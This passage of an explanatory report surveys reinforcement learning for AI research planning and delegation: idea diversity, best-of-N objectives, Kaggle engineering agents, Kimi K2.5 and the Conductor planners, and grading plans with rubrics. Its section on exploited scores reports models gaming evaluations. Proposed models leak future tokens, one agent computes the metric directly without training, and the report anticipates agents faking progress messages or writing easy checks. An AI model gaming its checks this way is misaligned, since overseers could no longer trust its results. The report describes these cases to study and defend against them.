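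There are two explanations for why reinforcement learning failed in Si and colleagues' experiment. One is the executor's inability to carry out complicated ideas. Many failed runs involved extensive changes or software packages that the system didn't support. One failed idea, which Claude-4.5-Opus proposed during the search, was to mix information from the previous two or three tokens into each token before the attention step. Si and colleagues note that it closely resembles a technique in a recently published paper. In the reinforcement learning runs, an idea like that would have scored zero.

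The other explanation is that the objective is at fault. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) argues that standard reinforcement learning inherently fails to raise the best score, because maximising the expected reward favours predictable results and penalises variance. In fact, variance alone does not lower an expected reward, since an even chance of 10 points or of nothing is worth the same as a certain 5. But maximising the expected reward gives no bonus for a rare, very high score. The heavy penalty for risky ideas on the pre-training problem came from the scoring, under which a crash lost about 27 times as much as the record idea gained.

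A better executor would remove much of that penalty. Training in which proposals never crash would show how much remains, and Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *REI*. They taught models to suggest software improvements by training them on the history of code repositories, which records what engineers changed and how well it worked. A second model, the verifier, learned from that history to predict whether a change would help. They then used GRPO to reward suggestions according to the verifier's predictions, so no idea lost its reward because a coding agent failed to implement it.

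The proposals still became less varied. On a benchmark built from nanoGPT speedrun records, the average number of distinct methods among eight ideas fell from 3.7 to 3.0, and the most common family of methods grew from 42% to 62% of the ideas. The team then compared verifiers that ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time, and the most common family made up 49%, 59% and 63% of the ideas, respectively. This is evidence that noisy scores were not the main problem. A more accurate score lets the algorithm find the family with the best average sooner, and it then proposes more ideas from that family.

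On the training task, both the average idea and the best of eight improved, unlike in the experiment by Si and colleagues. However, this improvement was measured only by the verifier. On other tasks, the average fell slightly and the best of eight hardly changed. The model's top idea for nanoGPT came from a suitable family in 22% of cases, down from 39% before GRPO. If the test had 23 cases, which would fit all the published scores, that is a drop of only four cases.

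Both explanations therefore seem partly right. With a stronger executor, training should no longer penalize ideas just for being complicated, but this evidence suggests the model would still concentrate on whichever kind of idea does best on average.

### Attempts to keep the ideas varied

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the mathematics problem:

- Results from the previous round went into the prompt. This brought no significant improvement in the early rounds.
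- A small bonus for longer output stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose.
- A penalty for resembling the previous round's ideas kept the similarity steady. The scores rose, but not markedly faster than in the main run.

They stopped all three early, so longer training might still have helped. The third remedy also measured similarity by counting shared tokens. Both Zou and colleagues and He and colleagues found that the underlying methods can converge while the wording stays varied, so such a penalty may miss this convergence. A model could avoid the penalty by describing the same averaging trick in new words.

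Zou and colleagues instead label each idea with its family of methods. Their algorithm lowers the scores of ideas from families that usually do well and raises those of ideas from families that usually do badly. The best idea of each family in the group keeps its original score, so the algorithm doesn't penalize a strong idea for coming from a successful family. On the nanoGPT benchmark, the number of distinct methods rose to 3.8, and at least one of the eight ideas came from a suitable family in 91% of cases, compared with 70% under GRPO.

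They also tested the method on Alibaba's recommendation system, where a coding agent implemented the proposals and actual training runs measured whether they helped. The model's top idea improved the system in 69% of cases with the correction and 68% without it. At least one of its top three ideas did so in 83% of cases with the correction and 79% without it. For human experts, the figures were 32% for the top idea and 49% for the top three. The trained model had learned from the history of such systems, so this tests whether it can continue a familiar kind of work.

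### Rewarding the best of several attempts

The objective itself can also change. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a model on the very problem that it is trying to solve and gives extra weight to high scores. Leaving out the choice of starting point, its objective is

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[e^{\beta R(a)}\big]$$

where $R(a)$ is the score of attempt $a$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours the top. An attempt's weight in the update is $e^{\beta R(a)}$ divided by the average of that quantity. When $\beta$ is close to zero, this amounts to maximising the average score, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches maximising the best one.

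With the pre-training scores above and a $\beta$ of 100, the record idea would get about three times the weight of an idea that matched the baseline, and a failed idea would get almost none. Under GRPO, the record idea's advantage was only a tenth larger than that of the idea that matched the baseline. Si and colleagues did not try this kind of objective.

According to *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, a large $\beta$ makes early training unstable, while a small one leaves almost no signal later, when improvements become tiny. The method also chooses which earlier solutions to build on based on the best result that has come from each, not the average.

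*CURIO* (2026) points out that strong weighting towards top scores can also discourage directions that score poorly now but might produce better results later, so it adds a curiosity bonus. When the model picks an unlikely token, a second predictor estimates how the model's internal state will change, and the model gets a larger reward if the estimate is wrong. This bonus can reward research ideas that are unfamiliar but bad.

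An objective that favours the highest score will also favour ideas that happened to get a good random seed. In the mixture project, 128 identical plans would produce somewhat different losses, and heavy weighting would reinforce the luckiest one as if it were a better plan. A lab would need to repeat the top runs before training on them.

### Training on machine-learning engineering

Some of the most encouraging results come from machine-learning engineering, where a model writes a program that trains another model on a given dataset. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each of 12 tasks from the data-science competition site Kaggle. Each copy trained for one to three days on eight GPUs. The best of 128 programs improved during training, and on average it ended up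 22% better than the result from prompting Claude-3.5-Sonnet, a much larger model, for 24 hours.

So reinforcement learning on experiment results can raise the best score as well as the average. The starting point probably explains much of the difference from Si and colleagues' results. A 3-billion-parameter model can make many easy improvements by learning standard methods, whereas Qwen3-30B had to improve on a working baseline. Yang and colleagues also chose only tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid program in 128 attempts. The reward was the score on the test data, which they also used to pick and report the best program, so the results don't show how well the programs would do on fresh data.

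Their model also came to favour easy solutions, but for another reason. Many training systems run attempts in parallel and update the model as results arrive. Fast programs finish first and slow ones may run out of time, so more of the updates come from fast programs. On a task that involved predicting which requests for free pizza succeed, the model ended up using a simple statistical method that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored better.

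Yang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each update by the program's running time. Their derivation assumes that a program taking ten times as long produces a tenth as many results, which overstates the bias in a system that waits for every run to finish. With the correction, the model found better methods that took longer to run, though the average running time of its programs still tended to fall. A planner trained on projects of different lengths would face the same bias on a larger scale, because it would learn from one-day projects for weeks before the first month-long project produced a result.

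They also gave partial credit to programs that failed. A program that completed no stages scored −10, and each completed stage, such as loading the data or training the model, added 0.1. Valid programs received their true score, generally between −1 and 1. With partial credit, average scores rose faster, and fewer training runs ended without any valid program. However, this intermediate reward measures how much of the program ran, not whether its approach was good.

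Plain outcome rewards have done worse when training started from a stronger model. *MLExpert* (2026) first trained a model to imitate expert solutions, and the model then won a medal in 62.1% of attempts on a set of Kaggle competitions. Further training with GRPO on whole attempts lowered this to 56.1%, and a method similar to PPO lowered it to 60.6%. A new method that learns from feedback on shorter stretches of an attempt raised it to 72.7%. If there were 66 attempts, which fits all four percentages, GRPO lost four medals and the new method gained seven. GRPO's drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that GRPO helped.

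Running the experiments is also slow, so researchers often train on attempts from older versions of the model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) avoids this by generating artificial tasks that run quickly enough for every attempt to come from the current model. These fast tasks make training practical, but a planner can't learn from them when a slow experiment is worth running.

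In all this work, a single model writes a complete solution or proposes a single change. The version closest to decomposition would have an agent break a machine-learning problem into components and solve them one at a time, but Yang and colleagues leave this to future work.

### How models exploited the scores

A score from a real experiment is harder to game than a grader's opinion, but models still sometimes proposed ideas that gamed it. Early in their work, Si and colleagues several times saw ideas that changed the attention mechanism so that it leaked future tokens. A model that can see the token it has to predict gets an excellent score without learning anything useful. In response, they used a test procedure that supplies the text one token at a time and fixed the evaluation settings so that no idea could change them. For the mathematics problem, they put the validation code in a separate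 file that the executor couldn't read or change. The reported runs used these defences.

In one of the Kaggle tasks that Yang and colleagues used, the program had to pick out the words in a tweet that expressed its sentiment. The score measured the overlap between the chosen words and the correct ones. The model learned to write programs that calculated this overlap measure directly and searched each test tweet for the phrase that scored highest, without training anything. Yang and colleagues blame the sparse reward, since loading the training data was difficult and skipping it was an easier way to score.

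They also foresaw that the model could exploit partial credit. The system tracks a program's progress through messages that the program prints, such as a note that the data has loaded. If the model in training wrote those messages, it could earn credit by printing them without doing the work, so a separate, frozen copy of the model adds them. A research planner would need a similar safeguard, because it would write the check for each subtask. If its reward depended on how many subtasks passed, it could earn more by writing easy checks.

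## Training a model to divide work among other models

Several teams have trained models to divide work among other models, rewarding them mainly for the final result. The training tasks were web searches, mathematics problems and short programs, where subtasks take minutes and answers are easy to check. The largest published case is Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 papers and systems in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and called Kimi K2.5 the clearest public example of a trained planner among them. The coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic also delegate to subagents, but Zhang found no public statement on whether either company uses reinforcement learning to train this skill.

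### What Kimi's planner controls

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes the method, which Moonshot calls parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The planner can search the web, read pages and run code itself. It can also delegate, using one tool to create an executor with a name and a written description of its role, and another to send an executor a task. The planner can send many tasks at once, and each executor returns a single message when it finishes. The planner therefore decides whether to delegate, how many executors to create, what each one does and what to do with their reports.

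In one demonstration, a user asked for a web page about 24 hours of video-game footage, stored in 32 files. The planner created 32 executors and gave each a file to analyse and a place to save its results. After reading the results, it chose the best moments and created nine more executors to cut clips of them. These subtasks had stated inputs and outputs, and the second group depended on the first group's results.

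*SwarmBench* (2026) tests language models as planners of this kind. It describes each executor by its role, the model it runs on, its tools and the information it starts with. Kimi's planner can also include a check in a task, but neither of its delegation tools requires one.

Training changes only the planner's weights. The executors are frozen earlier versions of the model, and the algorithm treats their reports as information the planner received, like a web page. Moonshot froze the executors because training them with the planner was unstable and made it hard to tell which model's decisions had caused a result. To save compute, Moonshot started with small executors and moved to larger ones later in training.

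### A reward with two temporary bonuses

The reward for an attempt has three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final answer. The first, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, is a bonus for creating executors. It guards against what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the planner learns to do all the work itself. This can happen because a new planner delegates badly. Suppose it succeeds 50% of the time alone and 40% of the time with executors (invented figures). An outcome reward would then make delegation rarer, and the planner might stop delegating before it had learned to do it well. A bonus of 0.15 would raise the average reward for delegating from 0.40 to 0.55, above the 0.50 for working alone, so the planner would keep practising.

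The planner can collect that bonus by creating many executors without dividing the task usefully. The second term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, therefore rewards the share of subtasks that executors complete. It discourages impossible or meaningless subtasks, but a planner could still earn both bonuses by assigning easy work that adds nothing to the answer. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final answer.

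Moonshot also chose tasks that make delegation worthwhile because a single agent would struggle to finish them within the step limit. Some require searching many independent sources, some require several lines of reasoning that are combined late in the task, and others involve long documents or many downloads. The prompts never tell the planner to delegate.

The limit counts "critical steps", which measure the longest chain of work instead of the total:

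$$\text{Critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

Here $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the planner takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number that executor $i$ takes. If the planner divides 70 search steps among four executors, giving one 40 and the others 10 each, the stage counts as 41 critical steps. A more even division of 17, 17, 18 and 18 counts as 19. Creating extra executors helps only if it shortens the longest job.

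Moonshot trained a planner mainly on outcomes, as the optimistic view would suggest. But it didn't expect outcomes alone to teach the planner to start delegating, so it added bonuses and a set of tasks designed to favour delegation.

### How much Kimi gained

| Test | One agent | Planner with executors |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
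| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the planner and its executors also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The speedup was larger for higher target scores.

Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp may have come from having more room to read. A single agent has to keep everything it reads in one context, the text a model can take in at once, and Moonshot counted an attempt as a failure if the context overflowed. When the single agent could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9, which narrowed the gap to 3.5 points. Dividing the work still took far fewer critical steps. The largest task set in the table is also the one Moonshot designed to reward parallel work.

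These comparisons are with a single agent rather than an untrained planner with the same executors, so they can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the set-up. Chen and colleagues list this as a general open problem in research on long tasks, where it is often unclear how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the software around it. But accuracy on Kimi's training tasks and the amount of parallel work both rose steadily during training, which suggests that the planner learned something. All the figures come from Moonshot, and Zhang says nobody has independently verified the reported scale of up to 100 executors, or 300 for the later K2.6.

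### Trained planners against untrained ones

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) at the company Sakana AI trained a 7-billion-parameter planner, the Conductor, to direct seven other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The Conductor writes a complete plan of up to five steps before any work begins. For each step, it writes a subtask, chooses a model to do it and decides whether that model is given the earlier answers.

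The Conductor's training set contained 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for a plan that the software couldn't read. Delegating earned no bonus, since the Conductor can't answer a question itself. Early in training, its subtasks were sensible but included no checking. By the end, it often had one executor plan a solution, another write it and a third verify it. It also used more steps for programming problems than for general-knowledge questions.

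Nielsen and colleagues then put GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the planner's place, with no further training. In the results below, these planners could choose among the three strongest executors:

| Test | GPT-5 as planner | Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner | Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.4 | 70.3 | 83.9 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 33.1 | 35.1 | 37.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
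| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 86.4 | 87.6 | 87.5 |

Of the four tests, only LiveCodeBench also supplied training problems, which came from an older version. On LiveCodeBench, the Conductor beat the better untrained planner by 13.6 points. On the other three tests, it led by an average of 0.9 points. Training made a small model plan as well as much larger ones, but it clearly beat them only on the kind of task it had trained on.

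Training taught the planner, among other things, which executors to rely on. The untrained planners didn't account for Claude being weaker on LiveCodeBench or GPT-5 being weaker on BigCodeBench. When GPT-5 was the planner and could choose among all seven executors, it gave important jobs such as the final check to weak models, and its LiveCodeBench score fell to 50.9.

To find out how much the written subtasks mattered, Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor without them. This version still chose the executors and controlled what each one saw, but it gave every executor the same instruction, to solve the user's question. With tight limits on how much the executors could write, the scores were:

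| | Average of four tests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best single executor | 64.1 | 57.5 |
| Conductor without written subtasks | 70.5 | 58.6 |
| Full Conductor | 72.4 | 64.3 |

Without written subtasks, the Conductor kept about three-quarters of its gain over the best executor on average, but it lost almost all of the gain on LiveCodeBench. Splitting the work seems to have mattered most for programming problems, which come with many requirements, and much less for questions a few sentences long. In a separate experiment with GPT-5 as the only executor, the Conductor averaged 69.8 on the three unfamiliar tests in the earlier table, compared with 68.6 for GPT-5 alone and 72.9 for the Conductor with all its executors.

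The Conductor's prompt included four example plans that had worked in earlier training runs. Retraining the model without these examples lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 64.3 to 54.9. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour a model can already produce.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, trained a planner that works one step at a time. In their system, AgentFlow, the planner sets a subgoal and picks a tool, an executor uses the tool, and a verifier decides whether there is enough information to answer. If not, the planner sets another subgoal. Training changes only the planner. The training tasks were search questions and mathematics problems, and a grader with access to the correct answer gave each attempt a score of 0 or 1. The training algorithm, Flow-GRPO, applies that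 score to every subgoal in the attempt.

All parts of AgentFlow ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Its average score on six tests depended heavily on the planner:

| Planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same model, untrained | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o, a much larger model, untrained | 44.3 |
| The same model, trained to imitate GPT-4o's plans | 19.5 |
| The same model, trained on outcomes | 55.7 |

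This is the best evidence so far that a plain outcome reward can improve planning. The trained planner easily beat a larger model, even though the score doesn't show which subgoal helped. Imitation probably did so badly because the planner learned to copy GPT-4o's wording but not to recover from its own errors. Some of the improvement came from choosing better tools. On medical questions, for example, Google Search fell from 66% to 11% of tool calls, while Wikipedia search rose from 0% to 60%.

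Training a planner doesn't always help. In the BrowseComp experiment by Wu, Liu and colleagues, training the main agent alone slightly lowered its score. Dividing the work can also lower performance. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner that delegates to executors. The task was formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. On the hardest problems, with the largest token budget, a single GPT-5.4 agent solved 87.1%, while the planner and its executors solved 72.6%. The planner did better only at smaller budgets, up to about 120,000 tokens per problem.

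### New executors

A planner for research would have to work with executors that change every few months, or with people. None of these experiments tests that fully. Nielsen and colleagues gave the Conductor extra training with random subsets of its executors. When it was then limited to the open models, which it had rarely used before that training, it scored almost 10% higher than Claude Sonnet 4. But all the subsets came from the same seven executors, so the Conductor had practised with every one of them.

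AgentFlow's main comparisons used the same executors in training and testing. Li and colleagues later switched every part of the system to a 3-billion-parameter model, but they trained the planner again. Kimi's planner had to adjust when Moonshot replaced small executors with larger ones, but it continued to train after the change. It might cope well with an unfamiliar executor, since it can read the reports and reassign the work. The Conductor's standard version would have more trouble, because it commits to a complete plan before seeing any results.

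### From search to research

The mixture project includes some work that closely resembles these training tasks and some that doesn't:

| Part of the mixture project | Nearest trained case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Building filters for 24 kinds of text | A wide search, divided by source | Small, since the jobs are independent and a reader can inspect samples |
| Running 75 trials | Many downloads at once | The trials share a limited compute budget |
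| Fitting a trend to the scores | A step that builds on earlier answers | Small, since trial runs left out of the fit provide a quick check |
| Choosing the size of the trial models | None | Trials of any size can finish, so finishing doesn't reveal a bad choice |
| Responding when a filter changes | Planning again after a report | The change can make finished work out of date |
| Abandoning the question | None | The training tasks come with a fixed goal |

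A planner trained like Kimi's should be good at identifying which jobs can run at the same time. For instance, it might start the large run on the old mixture without waiting for the trial runs. Adding a verification step, as the Conductor tends to do, would also be useful if the planner could determine what to verify.

Kimi's reward terms would be less helpful. Trial runs with 1-million-parameter models finish at least as reliably as runs with 30-million-parameter models, so the bonus for finished subtasks wouldn't favour the better plan. Counting critical steps is a reasonable way to measure delay in web search, where every step is short, but in research one step could launch a ten-day training run. If a lab limited hours instead, the limit would favour the tiny trial models because they finish sooner. Neither limit would stop the planner from launching 512 trials in parallel when 75 would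 do, because parallel work adds almost nothing to either measure, so a lab would also have to penalise the planner for the compute it used.

Research results can change what the next subtask should be. Kimi's planner and AgentFlow get some practice at adjusting to results, since they read each report before deciding what to do next. But a web search seldom invalidates earlier searches, so search tasks give a planner little practice at deciding which finished work to keep after a change such as a revised filter.

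Planning is harder when the results show that the question was wrong. Suppose the trial runs find almost no difference between mixtures because the text is full of duplicates. The best decision might be to drop the mixture study and remove the duplicates. A planner trained on questions with known answers could instead learn to send another executor, because in its training a report of "nothing found" nearly always meant that the executor had missed something. In the mixture project, that habit would lead to more trial runs.

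Zhang divides a planner's work into five decisions: when to create an executor, which executor to give each task, how executors communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. As of May 2026, he had found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. In AgentFlow, a frozen verifier decides when to stop. A later version of the Conductor comes close to learning this, because it receives the answer its plan produced and can either accept it or plan another round. But accepting an answer as good enough is a different decision from dropping a question because it isn't worth answering.

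The evidence on transfer between short tasks is mixed. The Conductor had little advantage over untrained planners outside its training tasks. AgentFlow's planner, trained on search and mathematics, improved from 37% to 47% on science questions and from 17% to 33% on GAIA, a test of practical questions that require tools. Outcome training can therefore improve planning on new subjects, at least when the new tasks are short and have a definite answer. Neither result comes from a longer project, and training directly on such projects would be very expensive because their results take so long to arrive.

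Some research does have quick checks. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a planner that directed the translation of a mathematical theory into proofs a computer can check. Without being told how to organise the work, the planner gave three to five executors at a time separate sets of files so that they wouldn't overwrite one another's work. For some proofs, it sent one executor to scout the problem before another wrote the proof. It also alternated rounds of review and repair. A scout would be just as useful in the mixture project, where an executor could check the size of the trial models before anyone started all 75 runs.

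The planner in that project could also test whether the parts fitted together, because a full build of the combined files fails if they don't. A lab could use such builds to train planners on real research without waiting months for a result. In the mixture project, only the confirming run can test whether the parts fit together.

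## Grading plans with checklists drawn from papers

A lab can have someone judge a plan before work starts, as supervisors do with students' proposals, rather than wait for the confirming run. Goel and colleagues automated this judgement. They took both the assignments and the grading criteria from published papers, whose authors had already found out what such a study needs. The model they trained writes a complete research plan, but it doesn't have to divide the work into subtasks.

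### From a paper to a reward

Llama-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, first reads a paper and picks out up to three new insights. For each insight, it writes a research goal describing the problem the researchers faced, a list of 15 criteria for a good plan, and a reference solution summarising what the researchers did. A second model, Claude-4-Sonnet, cuts each list to ten criteria and keeps the best of the three sets. Papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, yielded 6,872 training goals. The team built similar collections from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

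One goal is to design a system that improves the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of the criteria for this goal repeat its stated requirements, such as full automation. Others cover points a planner has to think of for itself, such as trying out a wide range of uses or deciding when to stop revising.

During training, the planner sees only the goal. The grader is a frozen copy of the model that the planner started from, Qwen3-30B, and it also sees the criteria and the reference solution. A model can usefully grade its own plans in this way because checking a plan against an answer sheet is easier than writing one. The grader first has to list the plan's weaknesses, because models of this size were otherwise too lenient. It then compares the relevant part of the plan with seven general guidelines, which cover matters such as specific detail, overlooked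 flaws, justification and cost. A criterion counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation of any guideline. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\text{criteria satisfied}}{\text{criteria in total}} - \text{penalty}$$

where the penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the required format, and 0 otherwise. In early experiments without a limit, plans became much longer, because a longer plan touches on more criteria and model graders tend to prefer length.

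GRPO then compares eight plans for the same goal. With invented marks for eight mixture plans, the mean reward is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.255:

| Plans | Criteria satisfied | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | −0.39 |
| Two plans | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Two plans | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | +0.39 |
| One plan | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | +0.78 |
| One plan | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | +1.18 |
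| One plan of 800 words | 7 of 10 | −0.3 | −2.35 |

Training discourages the most complete plan far more strongly than any other because it is 50 words too long. The penalty also makes the plans with four satisfied criteria more likely. If the most complete plan had been within the limit, its reward of 0.7 would have raised the mean to 0.425, and training would have made those plans less likely.

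This reward avoids the delays of outcome rewards because it doesn't require an experiment. A mark out of ten has eleven possible values, so it can carry up to about 3.5 bits. If each batch held 64 goals, the 100 training steps used for the main machine-learning results produced about 51,000 graded plans. Si and colleagues needed thousands of GPU-hours of experiments to score 8,704 ideas.

### What the experts preferred

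Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to test the trained model. For each of 100 goals, three experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the untrained model. The comparisons took 45 minutes each, or 225 hours in total. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. On a ten-point scale of how useful the plan would be to an average graduate student, the trained model's plans averaged 7.89 and the untrained model's 7.31. A score of 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes.

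The experts often disagreed. All three preferred the trained plan for 31 goals and the untrained plan for two. If each expert had chosen at random, with a 70% chance of picking the trained plan, the expected numbers would be 34 and three. The comparison is rough because an expert could give both plans the same score, but it suggests that the experts generally preferred the trained model's plans and rarely agreed on which goals it had handled better.

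They also rated the criteria and judged 84% to be at least necessary for a good plan. The other 16% would be one or two of the ten criteria for a typical goal, and the reward weights them the same as the rest.

For a wider test, three stronger models, GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet, marked plans against the criteria. The figures below are averages over the three graders, each for a model trained on the field in question:

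| Field | Criteria satisfied before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6% | 31.4% |
| Preprints in eight subjects | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| Medicine | 39.6% | 45.0% |

The gains also carried over between fields. The model trained on medical papers improved by a relative 15% on machine-learning goals and 17.5% on the preprints. On the preprints, it did better than the model trained on them. It can't have learned facts about data mixtures from medical papers, so it probably learned general habits, such as stating controls and explaining each choice. It might also have learned what model graders score highly.

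GPT-5-Thinking, which did not receive this training, satisfied 46.5% of the machine-learning criteria, well ahead of the trained model. It was one of the three graders, but the other two also ranked it first. This somewhat supports the optimistic view of planning, since a more capable general model wrote better plans than a smaller one with special training. However, OpenAI may have used similar rewards to train GPT-5-Thinking.

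### Clearer goals, harder plans

The experts also compared the plans on five separate points, and the trained model lost on two of them:

| Question | Share preferring the trained plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results if carried out exactly? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates the question more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do, how and why? | 43.7% |
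| Which has fewer unnecessary steps and less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The last two questions are the closest to decomposition, because an executor needs to know exactly what to do and a planner has to leave out subtasks that don't help to answer the question. The loss on clarity is small. With about 300 comparisons, the margin of error is five to six points, so 43.7% is barely distinguishable from an even split. The loss on feasibility is much too large to be chance.

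The reward largely explains this result. Each additional control or comparison may satisfy another criterion, and the extra work lowers a plan's score only if the grader judges it wasteful. The word limit doesn't help much because it applies to the description, not the work. In the mixture project, a planner could write "repeat the trials at five model sizes" in seven words and multiply the number of trial runs by five. The experts might well expect that plan to produce a better result if carried out exactly, but still find it less feasible.

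But neither question directly tests decomposition. The experts imagined one graduate student carrying out the whole plan, so they didn't have to consider whether four executors could work from it separately or whether their results would fit together.

### Training past the point of improvement

The planner's reward kept rising throughout training. To check whether the plans were improving, Goel and colleagues also had Claude-4-Sonnet grade them, and its scores began to diverge from the reward after about step 120. This is over-optimisation, in which a higher score from the grader used in training no longer means better work. The planner had begun to add superfluous details, which may have led that weaker grader to mark the plans as more specific. The team therefore used the version from step 100 for its main machine-learning results.

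Stopping training early did not solve the problem of inefficient plans. Claude graded the plans as less efficient as training went on, while the planner's own grader recorded an improvement. The experts gave low marks for feasibility to plans from step 100, before the overall scores had diverged. A lab that tracks only the overall score could therefore miss a decline in one quality when the others improve.

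A lab that trains the most capable model also has no stronger grader to use as an alarm, and the paper acknowledges that such a lab would need human experts. Claude was a poor substitute for them even in this study, as its overall preference between two plans matched the experts' majority for exactly half of the goals.

The three graders together matched the majority for 69.2% of goals. Some of that agreement is chance, since the experts usually chose the trained model's plan and a grader could agree often by always choosing it too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

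$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 56% judging from the published figures. This gives a kappa of 0.297, plus or minus about 0.2, so the graders achieved about 30% of the possible improvement over chance. GPT-5-Thinking had the highest kappa of any single grader, at 0.44.

On single criteria, the combined graders agreed with the experts even less, with a kappa of about 0.14 to 0.16. When the experts marked a criterion as unmet, each model nearly always agreed, but when they marked it as met, the models agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. Strictness by itself wouldn't harm training, because GRPO compares plans with one another, and lowering every plan's score by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged. But a grader could harm training if it is strict about some kinds of plan and generous to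 others, as the planner's own grader seems to have been with complicated ones.

### New skills or existing ones?

Goel and colleagues suggest that their training may mainly bring out planning abilities the model already has. This would fit the results from mathematics, where changing 13 parameters was enough for a large gain. To teach new planning skills, they propose algorithms that learn from the grader's written comments as well as its marks. A comment can identify a specific problem, such as trial models that are too small, which would be hard to infer from a mark of six out of ten.

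Their experiments on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, show how much depended on the form of training. Claude-4-Sonnet marked the plans:

| Version of the model | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0% |
| Trained to imitate the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Rewarded using only the general guidelines | 20.9% |
| Rewarded using only the criteria from papers | 19.8% |
| Rewarded using both | 29.7% |

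The model trained by imitation copied the style of the reference solutions, down to their first word, but began to ignore requirements stated in the goal. The reference solutions were also poor examples, since they were summaries by Llama-4-Maverick that left out important details and satisfied only 24.1% of the criteria. The reward worked much better when the grader checked both whether a plan covered a point and whether it did so well.

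The last row also comes from training without GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the score was 23.3%. A planner may therefore need to change a lot to improve, but removing the penalty also lets it move further towards whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

### When the question gives away the criteria

A criterion is of little use if the planner can satisfy it by repeating the question. In the example about software tools, the goal says the system must be automatic, and the first criterion requires an automatic system. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this criterion leakage in *PaperGym*. They gave the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash the questions and criteria from several datasets and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone. It judged that it could infer 31.3% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning collection and 34.1%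 in their preprint collection, compared with between 11.9% and 19.2% in three other datasets.

PaperGym reduces leakage by dividing each paper into four parts: the goal, the background, the method and the experimental design. A model writes the question from the first two parts and a reference answer from the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then drafts ten criteria from the question alone and ten from the question and answer together, removes duplicates, and keeps the ten that matter most to the reference answer. This process reduced leakage to 3.7% when applied to 20,000 papers in computer science, physics and economics. The same model wrote the criteria and tested them for leakage, so a different judge might find more leakage.

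For the mixture project, a leaky question would specify a comparison "at equal compute", and the planner would then get credit for including one. A PaperGym question would describe the problem of choosing a mixture, and the planner would have to decide without a hint to check whether small models rank mixtures in the same order as large ones.

Some leakage is harmless or even desirable. A grader should mark down a plan that ignores a stated budget, for example. The graders in the earlier study also required details of how a plan would meet each requirement, so repeating the requirements shouldn't have earned credit. But each criterion about a stated requirement takes the place of one about a decision the planner has to make, and those decisions are nearly everything of interest in decomposition.

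PaperGym also uses the criteria twice in training. In the first stage, a copy of the model that is given the criteria acts as a teacher. The planner writes a plan without them, and at each token the algorithm moves the planner's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives feedback on every token instead of one mark per plan. The second stage is GRPO with the criteria as the reward. An 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests of research questions and plans rose from 33.7 to 38.6 with both stages, compared with 35.9 for GRPO alone.

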